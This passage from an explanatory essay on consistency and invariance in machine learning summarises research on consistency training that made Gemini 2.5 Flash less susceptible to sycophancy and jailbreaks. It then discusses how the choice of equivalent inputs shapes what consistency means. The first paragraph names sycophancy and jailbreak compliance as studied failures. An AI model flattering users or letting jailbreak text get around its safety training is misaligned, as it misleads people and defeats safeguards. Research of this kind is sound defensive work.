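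The same advantage applies to training. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to respond the same way whether or not a prompt contains a leading question or a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around its safety training. They used the model's own responses as training data, so nobody had to write ideal ones. The training made the model less susceptible to both. They argue that some alignment problems are better understood as failures of consistency than as failures to give the best response. However, the method is only as good as the model's original behaviour, since a model that already gives a harmful answer to the plain request can learn to give it more reliably.

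### Choosing which inputs to compare

The strongest objection is that the input relation mostly determines what consistency means, although the formula appears to settle it. Tramèr and colleagues prove a version of this for distances. Suppose a distance always placed an image closer to every image of its own class than to any image of another class. Given one labelled example per class, we could then classify any new image perfectly by finding the nearest example. Building such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification task.

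This objection is weaker against relations that cover only some of the pairs that deserve the same answer. A tester doesn't have to solve digit recognition to know that changing one pixel of a clearly written 3 by 0.01 leaves it a 3. But such a relation covers little of what people mean by consistency.

A badly chosen relation can require a model to discard information. *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026) proves that an invariant model can do no better than the least informative version of the input allows. Suppose two diagnoses are equally likely until a test result shows which is correct, and a hospital treats notes with and without the result as equivalent. A model that must give the same answer to both cannot use the result. Log loss penalizes a model by −ln p when it gives the true diagnosis probability p. This model's average log loss is at least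 ln 2, or about 0.69, while a model that uses the result could reach 0. The invariance score alone does not distinguish a model that ignores a harmless difference in wording from one that ignores the test result.

A transformation can preserve the correct label in one task and change it in another. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) gives the example of two images that differ by a 90-degree rotation, which typically show the same object and should get similar outputs. This is reasonable for photographs of cups, but two such rotations turn a handwritten 6 into a 9, so a model that is exactly invariant under 90-degree rotations cannot tell the two digits apart.
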